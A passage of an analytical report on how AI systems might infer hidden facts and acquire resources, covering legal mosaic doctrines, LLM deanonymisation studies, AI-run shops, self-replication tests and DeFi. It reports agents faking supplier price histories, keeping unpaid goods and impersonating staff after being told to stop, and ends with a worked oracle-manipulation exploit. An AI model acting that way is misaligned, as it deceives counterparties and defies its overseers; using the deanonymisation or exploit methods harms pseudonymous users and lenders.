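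Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether language models make such inferences during training. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and direction between places with made-up names, such as "City 50337", and real cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. Each made-up name stood for one of five large cities, including Paris. The researchers then asked the model which city each name stood for, without showing it the statements again. It named the right city 56 per cent of the time across the five cities. It could also use what it had inferred, for instance to pick a food eaten in the city from a list that included foods of neighbouring countries.

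It is impressive that the model combined thousands of separate statements without writing out any reasoning. But the result is poor for the amount of data, because the model had about 5,000 statements per city, with a little noise in the distances, and about three accurate distances are enough to fix a point on the globe. The researchers did not test how few statements would be enough.

The models did worse on other tasks. They could usually define simple hidden functions such as x + 14 from inputs and outputs alone, but they struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. When the training examples came from two unnamed functions, GPT-3.5 identified the pair more often than chance but was still wrong most of the time. GPT-3.5 essentially failed at the city task when it saw that task's examples in its prompt instead of being trained on them, though the researchers didn't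 let it reason in writing. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to make safety-relevant inferences of this kind, because those would be much more complex.

Inference is easier when the model has the relevant text in its prompt and can explain its reasoning. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether nine language models could infer eight personal attributes, including location, age, occupation and income, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. In the paper's example, a comment mentions waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that the writer was from Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

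GPT-4's first answer was right 85.5 per cent of the time, ranging from 63 per cent for income to 98 per cent for sex. The researchers then ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool that deleted the places, ages, organisations and numbers it detected. The model still identified about 55 per cent of locations from slang and other clues, down from about 86 per cent. The tool helped most where users had more or less stated the attribute, reducing accuracy by 41 percentage points, compared with 8 points on the examples that human readers had found hardest.

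The 85.5 per cent figure measures how well GPT-4 matched a careful human reader who could also see the names of the forums and search the web. The researchers had no independent record of who the users were, so they read the comments themselves and scored the models against their own conclusions. They counted only attributes of which they were fairly certain, which left 1,066 answers out of a possible 4,160. Because about three-quarters of the attributes had no answer to score, the figure doesn't mean that a stranger's comments reveal 85 per cent of these facts.

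Both experiments are dated, because developers have replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 several times since. In both, the more capable models generally did better. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both models, and in Staab and colleagues' tests the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 66 per cent and the smallest scored 51. The failures are therefore weak evidence about current systems. A system that has the distances in its context and can run a short program should identify Paris without much trouble.

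But each fact in these experiments had fairly few plausible values, and the text contained clues to it. Better models should infer more from the same clues. If a bank chooses an account number at random and no document mentions it, there are no clues, and a newer model has no advantage over GPT-3.5.

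## Combining harmless facts: mosaic doctrines in securities and secrecy law

Most facts about an institution leave clues, often spread over documents that nobody thought worth protecting. American lawyers call a significant conclusion assembled from such clues a mosaic, and they have argued about mosaics since the 1970s in two fields, insider trading and official secrets. In both, somebody receives several items, each trivial or harmless alone, and knows the subject well enough to combine them and learn something important that none of them contained.

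### Three facts about a tractor maker

Suppose an analyst at an investment firm follows a company that makes garden tractors. At the end of a quarter she has learned three things:

1. A supplier's newsletter reports that it shipped 18,000 gearboxes of a certain model that quarter.
2. A repair manual shows that each of the company's tractors contains one gearbox of that model, which fits nothing else.
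3. An officer of the company mentions on the phone that its stocks of gearboxes and finished tractors have hardly changed since the quarter began.

The first two facts are public, though few investors would read them. The third isn't public, but hardly anyone would buy or sell shares because of it. Together, the three facts imply that the company sold about 18,000 tractors. Its published accounts show that it sold 24,000 in the same quarter last year.

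The analyst then uses general theory to estimate profit from these facts. Suppose the company has fixed costs of $25 million a quarter, such as rent and salaries, and each tractor sells for $1,500 more than it costs to make. Last year's profit was 24,000 × $1,500 − $25 million, or $11 million. This year's is 18,000 × $1,500 − $25 million, or $2 million. Sales have fallen by a quarter and profit by more than 80 per cent. The analyst knows this before the company announces it. Somebody who had never heard of fixed costs could have all three facts and expect a much smaller fall in profit.

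### What an analyst may trade on

The analyst's conclusion is material nonpublic information in the ordinary sense. Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important because it significantly changes the total mix of information available. The Supreme Court set this test in TSC Industries v. Northway (1976), a case about shareholder votes, and courts later applied it to trading. Information is nonpublic until it reaches investors generally. An unannounced collapse in profits meets both conditions.

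American law has no general ban on trading with better information than the person on the other side, so an investor who knows more than the buyer may still sell her shares. Courts look at what the company told her and whether anyone broke a duty by telling her.

In SEC v. Bausch & Lomb (1977), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued a maker of soft contact lenses over interviews its chairman had given to analysts. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, compared such conversations to a fencing match on a tightrope. It found most of the chairman's remarks immaterial. His one serious slip was to estimate quarterly earnings, but the court thought he was unlikely to repeat it and denied the SEC an injunction.

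The same court came closer to separating lawful from unlawful disclosures in Elkind v. Liggett & Myers (1980). It acknowledged that a skilled analyst can combine seemingly inconsequential data with public information into a mosaic that reveals something material, but this did not make it unlawful to disclose the data. The company was liable because an officer had told an analyst, in confidence, that there was a good possibility earnings would be down. If the tractor company's officer had said this, the analyst would have received the conclusion itself rather than a piece of it.

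Dirks v. SEC (1983) protects analysts for a different reason. Raymond Dirks, who specialised in insurance companies, heard from a former officer of Equity Funding that fraud had vastly inflated its assets. He investigated, found employees who confirmed it, and told clients, who sold more than $16 million of the company's securities. The information was clearly material, but the Supreme Court cleared him. It held that someone who receives inside information takes on a duty not to trade only if the insider broke a duty by disclosing it, and that this depends on whether the insider stood to benefit personally. The former officer did not stand to benefit, because he was trying to expose a fraud. The Court also worried that a stricter rule would discourage analysts, whose research makes share prices more accurate.

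Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which the SEC adopted in 2000, puts a duty on the company instead. A company that deliberately gives analysts material nonpublic information must publish it at the same time. The SEC explained that a company may give an analyst immaterial information even if, unknown to the company, it completes a mosaic that is material. Information is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor, and the SEC did not want to punish a company because an unusually good analyst saw more in a remark than other people would.

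The mosaic defence fails when an insider has supplied the important part. Lawyers for the hedge fund manager Raj Rajaratnam argued in 2011 that he had traded on a mosaic of research. But prosecutors had recordings of insiders giving him unannounced corporate news, and the jury convicted him.

### An inference from an entrusted fact

A harder case is SEC v. Panuwat. In August 2016 Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy it. Within minutes he bought options on Incyte, another mid-sized company with cancer drugs, and Incyte's shares rose when the deal became public. Lawyers call it "shadow trading" when someone uses inside news about one company to trade in another. An analyst who knew of the deal might have expected Incyte's shares to rise, since a buyer who missed one such company would probably look at the next. The Regulatory Review's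 *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading* quotes the trial court's reasoning that the news was material to Incyte because both companies belonged to a niche section of the market.

But Medivation had given Panuwat the starting fact in confidence. Patterson Belknap's *Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum Penalty* quotes the test, under which the SEC had to show that he knowingly misused the information to trade, in breach of a duty to its source. The source was Medivation, so it didn't matter that he owed no duty to Incyte. A jury found him liable in April 2024, and the judge later denied him a new trial and ordered him to pay $321,000, according to Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat*.

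The verdict may be overturned. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard Panuwat's appeal on 11 June 2026. Medivation's policy barred employees from using inside information to trade in "another publicly traded company" and then listed kinds of company, such as suppliers and competitors. Panuwat argues that the policy covers only those kinds and that Incyte was not one of them, because the two companies' drugs treated different cancers. Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reports that one judge called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch" while another doubted several of the defence's arguments. The law firm thinks a new trial is the most Panuwat is likely to win. Law360 listed no ruling at the end of July 2026. If the Ninth Circuit upholds the verdict, it will be the first federal appeals court to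 accept the shadow-trading theory.

Panuwat probably needed less cleverness than the tractor analyst did. She may trade because the pieces of information she combined were public or immaterial. So far, he may not, because his information was a secret that belonged to his employer.

### Secrets made of unclassified pieces

In secrecy law, the mosaic doctrine gives the government a reason to withhold facts that seem harmless on their own. An early statement of it comes from the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Marchetti* (1972). Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer, wanted to publish a magazine article about the agency. The CIA's *The Marchetti Case, New Case Law* recounts that the agency sued to enforce the secrecy agreement he had signed when it hired him, and won a permanent injunction. The Fourth Circuit reasoned that judges shouldn't second-guess what counts as secret, because an item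 that looks trivial to an uninformed reader may mean a great deal to someone who knows many other items, and judges seldom know them.

In the D.C. Circuit case *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), 27 people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War alleged that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had acquired their international messages without warrants. They wanted the agency to admit or deny this, and argued that a bare yes or no would reveal nothing about its methods.

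The D.C. Circuit called this argument naive. If the NSA had to say whose messages it had acquired, a foreign organisation that had corresponded with several of the plaintiffs by different routes could compare the messages acquired with those missed and work out which circuits the agency monitored. The court compared intelligence work to building a mosaic from thousands of innocuous pieces, and it let the NSA refuse to answer. The plaintiffs couldn't prove their case without the answer, so they lost.

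The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in CIA v. Sims (1985). The case concerned MKULTRA, a CIA programme of the 1950s and 1960s on controlling human behaviour. The Court allowed the agency to withhold the names of the researchers and of institutions where they had worked. An institution's name doesn't identify a researcher by itself, but the Court accepted that a foreign intelligence service might use it to work out who the researcher was.

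The classification rules contain a narrower version of the mosaic doctrine. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship. That relationship must meet the standards for classification and must not already be apparent from the individual items. For instance, a hotel booking, a fuel order and a list of cancelled leave might each be unclassified but together reveal the date of an operation. Because the individual items remain unclassified when the compilation is classified, an outsider who collects all three can make the same compilation.

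Securities law and secrecy law are based on the same idea, that a skilled reader can infer something important from facts that look harmless, but they respond to it in opposite ways. The SEC lets a company release such a fact because only a skilled reader will see what it means, and the D.C. Circuit let the NSA withhold one for the same reason. An analyst's trading moves the share price towards what the company is worth, which regulators want, whereas a foreign agency that learns which circuit is monitored will stop using it. Neither body of law tries to restrict the general theory that readers use to interpret the facts. Courts assume that skilled readers exist and consider whether particular facts can be released.

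### Whether the argument proves too much

Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, distinguishes the idea as a description of how information works, which is uncontroversial, from its use as an argument for withholding information. Governments usually use it in the second way, and that argument needs more support than the general observation that facts can be combined.

David Pozen made this criticism in detail in 2005, when he was a law student at Yale. He pointed out in an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts* that almost any fact could become dangerous when combined with some other fact, so the argument has no natural limit. It is also nearly impossible to rebut, because the government claims that an unknown adversary might use the item in an unknown way, and a requester can't show that no such adversary exists. Pozen expected agencies to turn to the argument when their other reasons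 for secrecy were weak.

Pozen's worst example was North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft, in which the government closed a whole class of deportation hearings to the press and public after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It did not have to show that any particular hearing would reveal anything. The court said it could not itself see the mosaic, but it deferred to the government. Pozen knew of only one case under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to request government records, in which a mosaic argument had lost. A reporter had asked for summary statistics on how often the FBI used a type of delayed-notice search warrant. The judge considered for himself whether the totals would help anyone evade a search and decided they would not.

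The government replies that the people who collect and analyse intelligence know which other pieces are in circulation, while a judge who sees one document does not. This is a good reason for some deference, and Pozen accepted it, but he objected to courts giving up on review altogether. Courts could still ask whether the threat was realistic, as the judge did with the warrant statistics.

Some evidence suggests that courts have been too generous, although it covers more than mosaic claims. *Defense and Deference* (Perlin, 2020), a study of how judges review FOIA's national security exemption, found that they upheld secrecy claims despite substandard submissions 76.2 per cent of the time. Agencies also seem to ask for more than they need. The government demanded 339 deletions from Marchetti's book, then reduced them to 168 after negotiating with his lawyers, according to the First Amendment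 Encyclopedia's entry *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*. The CIA was willing to see the other 171 passages in print, though that does not prove they were harmless.

### How much public pieces add

One way to test a mosaic claim is to ask what an adversary would lose if the pieces disappeared. Baker, Lachman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, did this in *Mapping the Risks* (2004). After the 2001 attacks, federal agencies had begun removing maps and other geospatial data from their websites in case terrorists used them to plan attacks. The researchers examined 629 publicly available federal datasets and considered whether an attacker would find each one useful, whether the same information was available elsewhere, and what the public would lose without it.

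They judged that fewer than 6 per cent of the datasets could be useful to an attacker, and that fewer than 1 per cent were both useful and hard to replace. None was essential to an attack. Attackers can usually choose among many targets, and they need only general knowledge and ordinary maps to do so. To carry out an attack, they need current details, such as a site's internal layout and its guards' habits. Federal maps rarely show these details, and attackers can often get them by observing the site in person.

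The RAND study counts against withholding public data by default. But the team rated datasets one by one, so the study is better evidence about whether individual datasets are scarce than about what someone could work out by combining hundreds of them. The ratings were expert judgements, and the team did not rule out that some public data would give an attacker a real advantage. In 2004, combining hundreds of sources also took a lot of human labour.

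### Language models that link posts to people

Language models have greatly reduced that labour. The best evidence concerns people who post online under pseudonyms and want to keep the link between their account and their name secret. A user may mention a city in one post, an employer's industry in another and an old university course in a third, none of which is enough to identify them on its own.

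Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether AI systems could match online accounts to real people. They began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web links and handles. The researchers then gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web.

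The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users, named the wrong person 25 times, and declined to answer in most other cases. Its recall, the share of findable people it correctly identified, was 67 per cent, and its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90 per cent. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers believe that a skilled human investigator could find the same clues but might need hours, so the main change is the lower price.

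The researchers also tested the agent on transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI. The AI company Anthropic had partly redacted the transcripts to make them safe to publish. The agent tried to identify the 33 scientists who had described their past research. It identified nine correctly, in the researchers' judgement, and gave two other names that didn't fit the transcripts. Outsiders can't fully check these results because the scientists' identities are not public.

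To match larger numbers of profiles, Lermen and colleagues built a system that runs in stages. It summarises every profile, searches for the most similar ones, has a model reason about the best hundred candidates, and gives a confidence score so that it can withhold a match when the score is low. They gave it 987 LinkedIn profiles to match against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
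|---|---|---|
| Older statistical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search by similarity of summaries | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search, then careful reasoning about candidates | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Comparing the last two rows gives the closest measure here of what the skilled reader contributes. Both methods used the same summaries, but at 99 per cent precision, reasoning about how the details fitted together found ten times as many people.

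Another experiment varied the number of pieces. The researchers split the activity of Reddit users who discussed films, so that each person's comments in one forum became one profile and their comments in others became a second. They then gave the system only film reviews extracted from the comments. At 90 per cent precision it matched 3.1 per cent of users whose two profiles had one film in common, and 48.1 per cent of those with ten or more. An opinion about one film is a nearly worthless clue, but ten of them identified almost half the people who had left them. (People who mention more films may differ in other ways too, so the number of films may not explain the whole difference.)

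These figures probably overstate the danger to a careful person. People who link an account to LinkedIn aren't trying to hide, so even with the link removed, their posts are likely to reveal more than a whistleblower's would. Lermen and colleagues make the same point, and cite earlier work in which the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

The estimates for larger groups need more caution. From tests on up to 89,000 accounts, the researchers projected recall of about 45 per cent among a million candidates, at 90 per cent precision. They also estimated that if only one in 10,000 of the people an attacker searched for had an account in the candidate pool, a version of the system tested on Reddit users could find about 9 per cent of those who did, again at 90 per cent precision. To achieve that, the system could falsely match only about one in a million of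 the people with no account. The experiment included about 5,000 such people, far too few to measure an error rate that low.

A developer who wanted to block this use of a model would also face a mosaic problem. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can detect such use reliably, because each request is an ordinary summarising, searching or ranking task. A filter checking requests one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

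Officials have responded to machine aggregation mainly by restricting large collections of data. A US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 limits transactions that would give China, Russia and four other countries access to Americans' sensitive personal data in bulk. It applies above set quantities, such as precise location data from more than 1,000 devices or health records of more than 10,000 people, even if the seller has removed the names. One reason given in the presidential order behind the rule was that advances in technology make it easier to re-identify people in such data. The rule resembles classification by compilation, but uses a numerical threshold instead of an official's judgement. However, it exempts publicly available information, which would include most of the forum posts in these experiments.

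## Tacit and local knowledge that theory leaves out

Facts can be pieced together only if somebody has written them down or at least said them aloud, and people who work in institutions rely on much that they never record. Writers in economics, philosophy and law have argued for more than a century that general theory underdetermines practice, meaning that quite different ways of running a market, an office or a court would fit the same theory. If they are right, an AI system could understand economics and company law perfectly and still be bad at making money.

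### Why theory and rules are not enough

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), by the economist Friedrich Hayek, argues against central planning on the grounds that no single person has the data it needs. Economic theory can show how to make the best use of resources once somebody supplies the data on what everyone wants and what is available. But besides knowledge of general rules, there is local knowledge, which Hayek described as knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. He thought a planning board could never gather such facts and act on them in time, and that the statistics it did receive would lump together things that differ in location and quality.

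The shipper could state the fact in one sentence, but Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote about knowledge that people can't state at all. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of recognising a face among thousands without being able to explain how. Tacit knowledge now usually means any know-how that practitioners use but have not written down, whether or not they could.

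The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), divided it by the reason it stays unwritten:

- People could write down relational tacit knowledge, but they keep it secret or don't realise that anyone needs it. The hidden positions of other traders belong here, as do the undisclosed details of a tax scheme.
- Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body, like balancing on a bicycle.
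- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like riding that bicycle through city traffic, which takes a feel for what other road users expect. People acquire it by taking part, and it changes as the society does.

Collins thought a machine could in principle be built to balance, but he doubted that one could acquire collective tacit knowledge without living among people. He wrote this before language models were trained on billions of pages of human conversation, so his doubt may be less justified now.

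The political scientist James C. Scott applied a similar idea to administration in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He used the Greek word *metis* for the practical skill that keeps an organisation working, and his best evidence of its importance is the work-to-rule strike. Paris taxi drivers with a grievance would sometimes obey every article of the traffic code, which brought the city's traffic to a halt. An AI system that had learned an office's work only from the procedures manual might bring the office to a halt in a similar way.

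Legal scholars had noticed the problem even earlier. Roscoe Pound's *Law in Books and Law in Action* (1910) contrasted the rules that are supposed to govern people's dealings with the ones that actually do. For instance, the law protected suspects from having to incriminate themselves, but the police routinely bullied them into confessing. The gap can also exist without any wrongdoing. Sweden has one national Alcohol Act, but municipalities handle the permits and may process them differently, according to Verksamt.se, an official Swedish website for businesses.

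Stewart Macaulay found such a gap between contract law and business practice. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), he interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers, mostly connected with manufacturers in Wisconsin. They often settled disputes without looking at the contract or mentioning the law, because quoting clauses to customers might drive them away. Many had no enforceable contract. One packaging company checked its records and found that in each of four years it had failed to agree binding terms on between 60 and 75 per cent of its orders.

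These arguments show that theory is incomplete, but not that the missing part always matters. Hayek was criticising people who wanted to run a whole economy, whereas someone who wants money from one bank needs local knowledge of only that bank. Theory can also come to include some of what it used to leave out. Law students now read Macaulay, so a model trained on legal textbooks will have learned that firms avoid suing each other, but textbooks don't record which supplier prefers a phone call to a formal letter.

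### Unrecorded facts, unwritten skill and standing

A newcomer to an institution lacks three things that people often confuse. Somebody who wants to open a bar, for example, needs unwritten facts, such as which official handles the applications and that she is away in July. They also need skill that can't be fully written down, such as telling from a landlord's voice whether he has another tenant waiting. The bar also needs standing, which covers reputation, licences and legal identity.

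Knowing all about alcohol licences doesn't give a person the standing of a licence holder, but knowledge can let somebody use another person's standing. The Bangladesh Bank thieves used the bank's computers and passwords to send payment orders to the New York Fed in the bank's name. The Fed would have ignored orders sent in the thieves' own names.

### AI agents that run shops

Whether these gaps would stop an AI system from acquiring resources is partly an empirical question. Since 2025, some of the evidence has come from vending machines run by language models. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has put language models in charge of several small businesses, at first in simulation.

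*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The model had to find wholesalers, order stock by email, set prices and keep the machine full. Another language model wrote the wholesalers' replies, and a formula set each day's sales from prices, the weekday, the season and the weather. Backlund and Petersson chose the task partly because many of the scenarios that worry safety researchers require an AI system to acquire capital.

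Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218 over five runs. The one person who tried the task ended with $844 after five hours. But every model had runs that went badly wrong. In its shortest run, Claude treated a delivery as complete when it hadn't arrived, failed to stock the machine, declared the business closed, and then tried to contact the FBI because its account was still being charged the $2 fee.

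The second version of Vending-Bench lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives recent results, again with a starting balance of $500.

| Model | Average balance at the end of the year | Multiple of the starting money |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 times |
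| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 times |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 times |

According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. The models have become less gullible. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the earlier GPT-5.1 did poorly because it trusted its suppliers too much, and it once paid a firm that had gone out of business. By September 2026, models were deceiving their suppliers. Opus 5.5 gave suppliers fake price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

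The simulation contains hardly any local knowledge in Hayek's sense, because everything that affects sales is either in a formula or available through the agent's tools. It mainly tests whether a model can keep making sensible decisions for a long time. Real shops are a better test of the other gaps.

In the first phase of Project Vend, in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and secretly acted as its wholesaler. The shop lost money. Anthropic reported that Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

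Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and a second agent as chief executive. The business mostly stopped having weeks with a loss and expanded to New York and London, but the agent running it was still easy to fool. Futurism reports that when Wall Street Journal reporters got their own machine with $1,000 to spend, the agent bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and went broke.

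In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, which also runs on Claude. The company took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna forecast a profit within three months and that the founders thought this unlikely.

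The founders were right, but accounts of the loss conflict. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reported that the shop had lost $62,000 after four months. A month later, etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reported that just over $60,000 of the budget was left, with about $20,000 in revenue and $20,000 spent on the AI itself. The two reports may count different costs, since five months' rent alone would be $37,500.

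Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm that April, run by an agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini. *Meet Mona* (Daily Sabah, 2026) reported that the café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks but had less than $5,000 of its budget left. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

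### What the agents lacked

*AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same kind, points out that profit figures from such tests don't explain why a business failed. The individual mistakes are more useful. Most of those below come from Anthropic and Entrepreneur. The café mistakes come from Andon Labs' own account, quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026), and from PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

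| What the agent did | What it most likely lacked |
|---|---|
| Sold metal cubes for less than it had paid | A local fact: it quoted prices without checking the cost |
| Charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a fridge that held it free | Judgment: a customer had pointed out the free fridge |
| Nearly signed a contract fixing January's onion price | Rule text: a 1958 US law bans such contracts |
| Offered somebody a security job at $10 an hour | Rule text on the minimum wage, and the standing to hire |
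| Ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove | A local fact about the kitchen |
| Sent the police a sketch of the street for a seating permit | A local fact: it had never seen the street |
| Approved leave that left the shop with no staff | Judgment |
| Wrote to the alcohol licensing office in employees' names | Standing |

Some rows could be classified differently. Claudius had very likely come across the Onion Futures Act in its training data, so it may have lacked only the habit of checking. Anthropic suspects that many of the mistakes came from training the models to be helpful, which left them doing business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Local knowledge would not correct that disposition, which a system intent on making money may not have.

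None of the mistakes seems to come from a lack of general theory. Claudius could surely have explained why people don't pay for what they can get free. The mistakes are decent evidence that theory is not enough to run even a very small shop, but we can't infer from them that a system could manage without theory, because all of these models were trained on the textbooks.

The list is also biased towards funny mistakes, because people rarely write articles about routine tasks that an agent does correctly. Luna and Mona did find suppliers, hire staff and open for business.

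### What email, logs and recorded calls supply

One reply to Hayek and Polanyi is that much local knowledge is now recorded. A clerk who would once have told a colleague about a delay in person now types it into a chat channel. Companies keep emails, order histories and recordings of calls, which software can transcribe. An AI system with access to these records can read in an afternoon what a new employee would take months to pick up.

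Project Vend supports this for unrecorded facts. In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a database of its customers and orders, and an inventory system that always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. Anthropic also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request, and listed this as one of the most helpful changes. It compared such procedures to an institutional memory. The size of the effect is unclear because Anthropic upgraded the model at about the same time and the staff were getting tired of haggling.

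A record helps only if the agent reads it. In the original Vending-Bench, Claude wrote itself a long summary every day but never reread one. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna eventually dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that it had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. Newer models may well fix this, but some facts will still never enter the record, because people who want to keep something quiet will say it in person. Local knowledge also goes out of date, so an agent can't learn from last month's emails which ship is half empty today.

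Records supply less of the missing skill, but probably more than Polanyi would have expected. Nobody has written down how people recognise faces, yet software trained on millions of labelled photographs now recognises them well. A model might likewise learn to negotiate from thousands of recorded negotiations without anyone stating the rules. It would need many examples and the outcome of each, but the archive of a single office may contain plenty of routine approvals and only two or three real crises.

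### Standing and identity checks

An AI system can't get the standing to deal with officials from records, though records can make that standing easier to fake. Mona knew the employees' names, so it could write to officials as one of them, and it reasoned that they would answer a person faster. When Andon Labs told it to stop, it wrote under another colleague's name. It had obtained the outdoor seating permit through a police website that did not require BankID, Sweden's electronic identity system. If the site had required BankID, knowing the rules for outdoor seating wouldn't have got Mona past the login page.

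Banks have to confirm their customers' identities through know-your-customer checks. The UK government's AI Security Institute included such checks in *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025), a set of 86 tasks based on the skills an AI system would need to copy itself onto new computers and keep running there. The five models tested could rent servers from cloud providers but struggled with the identity checks. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of at least one success in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9 of the 20.

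In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported that the best models' success rate on its self-replication tests was over 60 per cent, up from under 5 per cent in 2023, though it still thought real attempts were unlikely to succeed. That rate combines identity checks with purely technical tasks, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from getting past the checks.

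An agent with a human partner may not have to face an identity check, because the partner can use their own legal identity. The agent Luna interviewed applicants for its shop and chose whom to hire. Andon Labs signed the lease and is the legal employer of the staff, according to Fortune (2026).

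## Decentralized finance, where the specific facts are public

Decentralized finance (DeFi) consists of exchanges and lenders that run as smart contracts on public blockchains, with code replacing clerks and loan officers. Nobody checks identities there, so an AI agent can trade without a human partner to open an account. Bloomberg's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink* describes how attractive the sector has become to thieves. Most of DeFi's operational facts can be read for free, so it gives some idea of what a planner can then achieve with general knowledge.

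### What anyone can read

A blockchain is a record of accounts and transactions that many computers keep in identical copies. Ethereum, where much of DeFi runs, has its own currency, ether (ETH), and stores smart contracts. When somebody sends a transaction to a contract, the computers run the contract's code and agree on the result. They need the code and the balances to do this, so both are public, as is every past transaction.

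| What a planner wants to know | At a bank | At a DeFi lender |
|---|---|---|
| How much money is there | Mostly private | Public, up to the latest transaction |
| What conditions a payment must meet | Partly in internal manuals | Public, in the code |
| How earlier payments went | Private | Public |
| Whether a planned payment would go through | The planner has to send it | The planner can test it on a private copy |
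| The password or key of somebody in charge | Secret | Secret |

The key that controls a blockchain account is a large random number, so no theory can supply it. Almost everything else is free.

The private copy may matter most. In the earlier model of missing knowledge, the risk of alerting the target held back a patient planner. A planner that copies the blockchain to its own computer can fail there repeatedly without anyone noticing. A rehearsal like this would have shown the Bangladesh Bank thieves that their orders lacked an intermediary bank.

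### How a large trade moves a price

Many DeFi exchanges don't match buyers with sellers. Instead, a contract holds a pool of two assets, and anyone can swap one for the other. In the simplest design, the contract keeps the product of the two amounts constant:

x × y = k

Let x be the number of tokens in the pool and y the number of dollars (in practice, a coin that tracks the dollar). The quoted price of a token is y/x. Suppose the pool holds 3,000 tokens and $3,000, so k is 9 million and the price is $1. A trader adds $3,000. The pool now has $6,000, so it must hold 9,000,000 ÷ 6,000 = 1,500 tokens, and the trader receives the other 1,500. She paid an average of $2 per token, but the quoted price is now 6,000 ÷ 1,500, or $4.

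In general, adding d dollars multiplies the quoted price by (1 + d/y)², while the trader pays an average of only (1 + d/y) times the old price. After a big purchase, the quoted price is therefore much higher than the average price the buyer paid.

This is harmless until somebody relies on the quote. A smart contract can't look up outside prices by itself, so it needs a price feed, called an oracle, and an easy one to build uses the current quote on an exchange on the same blockchain. DeFi lenders can't sue an anonymous borrower, so they demand collateral worth more than the loan, and they need prices to value it. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) puts the usual requirement at 125 to 150 per cent of the loan.

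Suppose a lender takes its price from the pool above and lends up to 75 per cent of the collateral's value. The trader buys tokens, deposits them as collateral, borrows as much as she can and never repays the loan.

| Trader spends | Tokens bought | Quoted price afterwards | Loan | Trader's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 273 | $1.21 | $247.50 | Loses $52.50 |
| $1,000 | 750 | $1.78 | $1,000 | Breaks even |
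| $3,000 | 1,500 | $4.00 | $4,500 | Gains $1,500 |

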